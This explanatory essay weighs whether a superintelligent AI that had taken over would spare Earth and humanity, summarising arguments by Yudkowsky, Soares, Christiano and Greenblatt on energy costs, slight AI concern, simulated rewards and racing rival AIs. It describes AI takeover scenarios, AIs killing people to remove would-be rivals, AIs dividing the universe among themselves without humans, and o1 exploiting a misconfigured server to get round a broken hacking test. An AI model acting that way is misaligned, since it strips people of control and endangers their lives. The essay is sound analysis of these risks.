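Some people who want faster AI progress argue that a superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the Solar System has so much else to offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers them in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but being rich doesn't make him want to. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault may do some good with his money, but argues that wealth alone gives nobody a reason to pay for a goal they don't share.

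Working for the AI might not earn people enough to keep their sunlight. The economic law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but Yudkowsky argues that the law assumes both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that people can produce more of what an AI wants with Earth's sunlight than the AI could with the same light. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay.

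Yudkowsky's case also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight. He expects companies to keep building more ambitious systems, because an AI that gives up easily makes less money. His example is a 2024 hacking test in which the target program failed to start, and OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured server, restarted the target from there and made it print the answer. This shows persistence on an assigned task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy. Yudkowsky's deeper argument is that a complicated set of goals will probably include at least one that a little more energy would always help achieve.

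The $77 figure covers only the light that hits Earth. Leaving a gap for Earth in a swarm at Mercury's distance would give up about 30,000 times more sunlight, equivalent to about $2.4 million on Arnault's scale. Measured against the reachable universe, though, losing the entire Sun would matter less than delaying expansion by a fifth of a millisecond. Neither correction affects Yudkowsky's main point, because an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to give up anything for them. He adds that an AI that did care wouldn't need much of the Solar System to keep people alive, since eight billion human bodies use only 800 gigawatts.

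Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives further reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Burning the biosphere would give an AI energy early on, which might let its probes reach a few more galaxies. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. The researcher Carl Shulman replies in the comments that several AI guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the people alive, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's total.

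Yudkowsky and Soares make the wider case for alarm in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they don't object to expansion itself. Mindplex's review of the book, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, quotes a footnote saying that life from Earth should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder", but not in such a rush that people die trying to do it next year.

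### When a little concern is enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that unrestrained growth would wreck the human habitat. But in his reply to Soares, he guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year", and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. At Ord's rate, those fractions correspond to delays of five and a half years and two days. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that human societies spend much more than that on many minor causes. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for an AI to keep Earth livable.

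He also considers the climate effects of rapid industrialization a much more important threat than a Dyson sphere. The heat calculations support him on timing, because Earth becomes dangerously hot after eight to ten doublings of today's energy use, while capturing the Sun's whole output takes 44 doublings.

Ryan Greenblatt gives similar estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects keeping people alive to delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Neither he nor Christiano shows a calculation. By the formula above, losing eight doublings causes a delay of less than a month only if the doubling times on Earth and in space differ by less than about four days. That could happen in an economy that doubles every couple of weeks, like the fastest one Binder sketched, but not if factories on the Moon take two years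 to copy themselves. Even an eight-year delay would lose only 1.5 billionths of the total, though, so their larger point holds even if the delay is much longer than they estimate.

An AI could also keep people alive without preserving Earth. Greenblatt notes that it might boil the oceans while housing people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. He guesses that preserving people only as software could take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, and that preserving Earth would still take less than a billionth. An AI that cares very little about people might therefore preserve them only as software, because that takes the fewest resources, and not preserve Earth.

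Greenblatt lists several circumstances in which slight concern would not be enough. An AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it gained by 0.08%, more than 50 million times the fraction of galaxies lost through the delay. An AI might also be in a race with rivals, or never get around to such a minor goal.

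He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motivation to spare people at about 85%, and the chance that slight motivation would fail at around 15 to 20%. Assuming an AI takeover, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity and a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. With other causes included, he expects about half of all people to die. One reader who accepted most of his reasoning put the chance of even slight motivation at no more than 10 to 15%, and no experiment supports either that estimate or his 85%.

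Soares, by contrast, thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. An AI might also care about something that only resembles people, and replace real people with a version it liked better.

Others might reward the AI for sparing humanity. An AI could expect to meet aliens who cared about people and would trade for their survival. Christiano also suggests that civilizations that kept control of their own AIs could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward those that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people to be safe. If it saw a one-in-ten-million chance of earning 1% of a universe this way, the expected reward would be a billionth of a universe, enough to make up for a delay of five and a half years. The argument works only if the AI takes such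 offers seriously. Soares is sceptical of this style of reasoning, though he considers it plausible that an AI would save records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, which wouldn't require a habitable Earth.

Bostrom proposed a more direct way to divide the universe in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI that does whatever is morally best and concludes that it should convert all matter, including the matter in people, into whatever produces the most pleasure. As a compromise, he suggested keeping a small preserve for humanity, perhaps the Milky Way, and letting the AI have the rest, though someone would still have to make the AI respect the boundary. Among 20 billion galaxies, one average galaxy is worth about four months of delay. The Solar System's territory alone would be worth less than a millisecond, but keeping builders out of it could delay the main launches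 by years, as in the Alpha Centauri case.

If people stayed in control, most would have far more than a slight preference for Earth. A commenter on *On eating the sun*, a LessWrong forum post, expects that under any system that respected human rights, the vast majority would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. The commenter thinks that if humanity were still in charge, it probably wouldn't dismantle the Sun at all, except under something like a fanatical dictatorship.

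### Rivals in a hurry

A few days' delay barely changes the total resources available, so a single builder loses very little by waiting. Among several rivals, however, a few days' lead could give one side a much larger share. In his interview with Forethought, Binder argues that competition makes it hard to hold growth down, and that physical output matters for military and other hard power. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

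Suppose two rivals have equally large industries that double every year, and they later divide the universe in proportion to their industries. If one pauses for a month, its share falls from 50% to 48.6%, so it loses almost 3% of what it would have had. That is about two billion times the fraction that a builder without rivals would lose by pausing for a month. If one rival paused for a year, its share would fall to a third.

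If both paused for a year, each would keep its half and lose only one part in 5.5 billion of it. Both might therefore prefer a joint pause, even though neither would want to pause alone. An agreement that limited waste heat on Earth would slow both sides equally, as long as they relied equally on Earth's industry. Compliance would also be fairly easy to check, since satellites can measure the heat and see the factories. Small seeds in space would be much harder to detect, but they wouldn't heat Earth, so the agreement could leave them out until their collectors began to block sunlight.

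Enforcement depends on how fast industry grows. If industry doubles every year, inspectors have months to notice a violation and other parties have time to respond before the violator doubles its strength. If it doubles every 16 days, a delay of a few weeks could be decisive. A country that refused to sign would also gain from everyone else's restraint.

Agreements between AIs might also leave people out. A commenter on Soares's post points out that several AIs could divide up the universe peacefully and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Another compares the AIs to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another while conquering everyone else.

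### Earth as a backup

A maximizer would also have to consider that its plan might fail. Dust between galaxies might destroy most of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, and nobody has tested the kind of replicator or launcher the plan needs. Better designs would be worth a long wait. Ord's rule is that the reachable volume rises with the cube of a probe's speed, so raising the average speed from 80% to 81% of light speed would bring almost 4% more galaxies within reach. That would justify waiting about 200 million years if there were no faster way to get the improvement.

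If the first seeds failed, Earth would be the only place from which to try again. It has the factories, the engineers, and the only known examples of life and of a technological civilization. If keeping Earth in working order raised the chance of eventual success by one in a million, that would justify a delay of about 5,500 years. Nobody can rebuild a biosphere, so a builder unsure of what it might need later would have a reason to keep Earth's biosphere until it knew more.

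This reason for sparing Earth is weaker for an AI that no longer needed human engineers. A hot planet covered with automated factories could also serve as a backup, and detailed records might replace much of what the AI could learn from living things. If it saw people as possible rivals, keeping them alive might seem to lower its chance of success. The need for a backup would also fade once working copies of the industry existed around several stars. But by then, growth on Earth would no longer make the launches happen sooner, and the builder would give up very little by sparing the planet.
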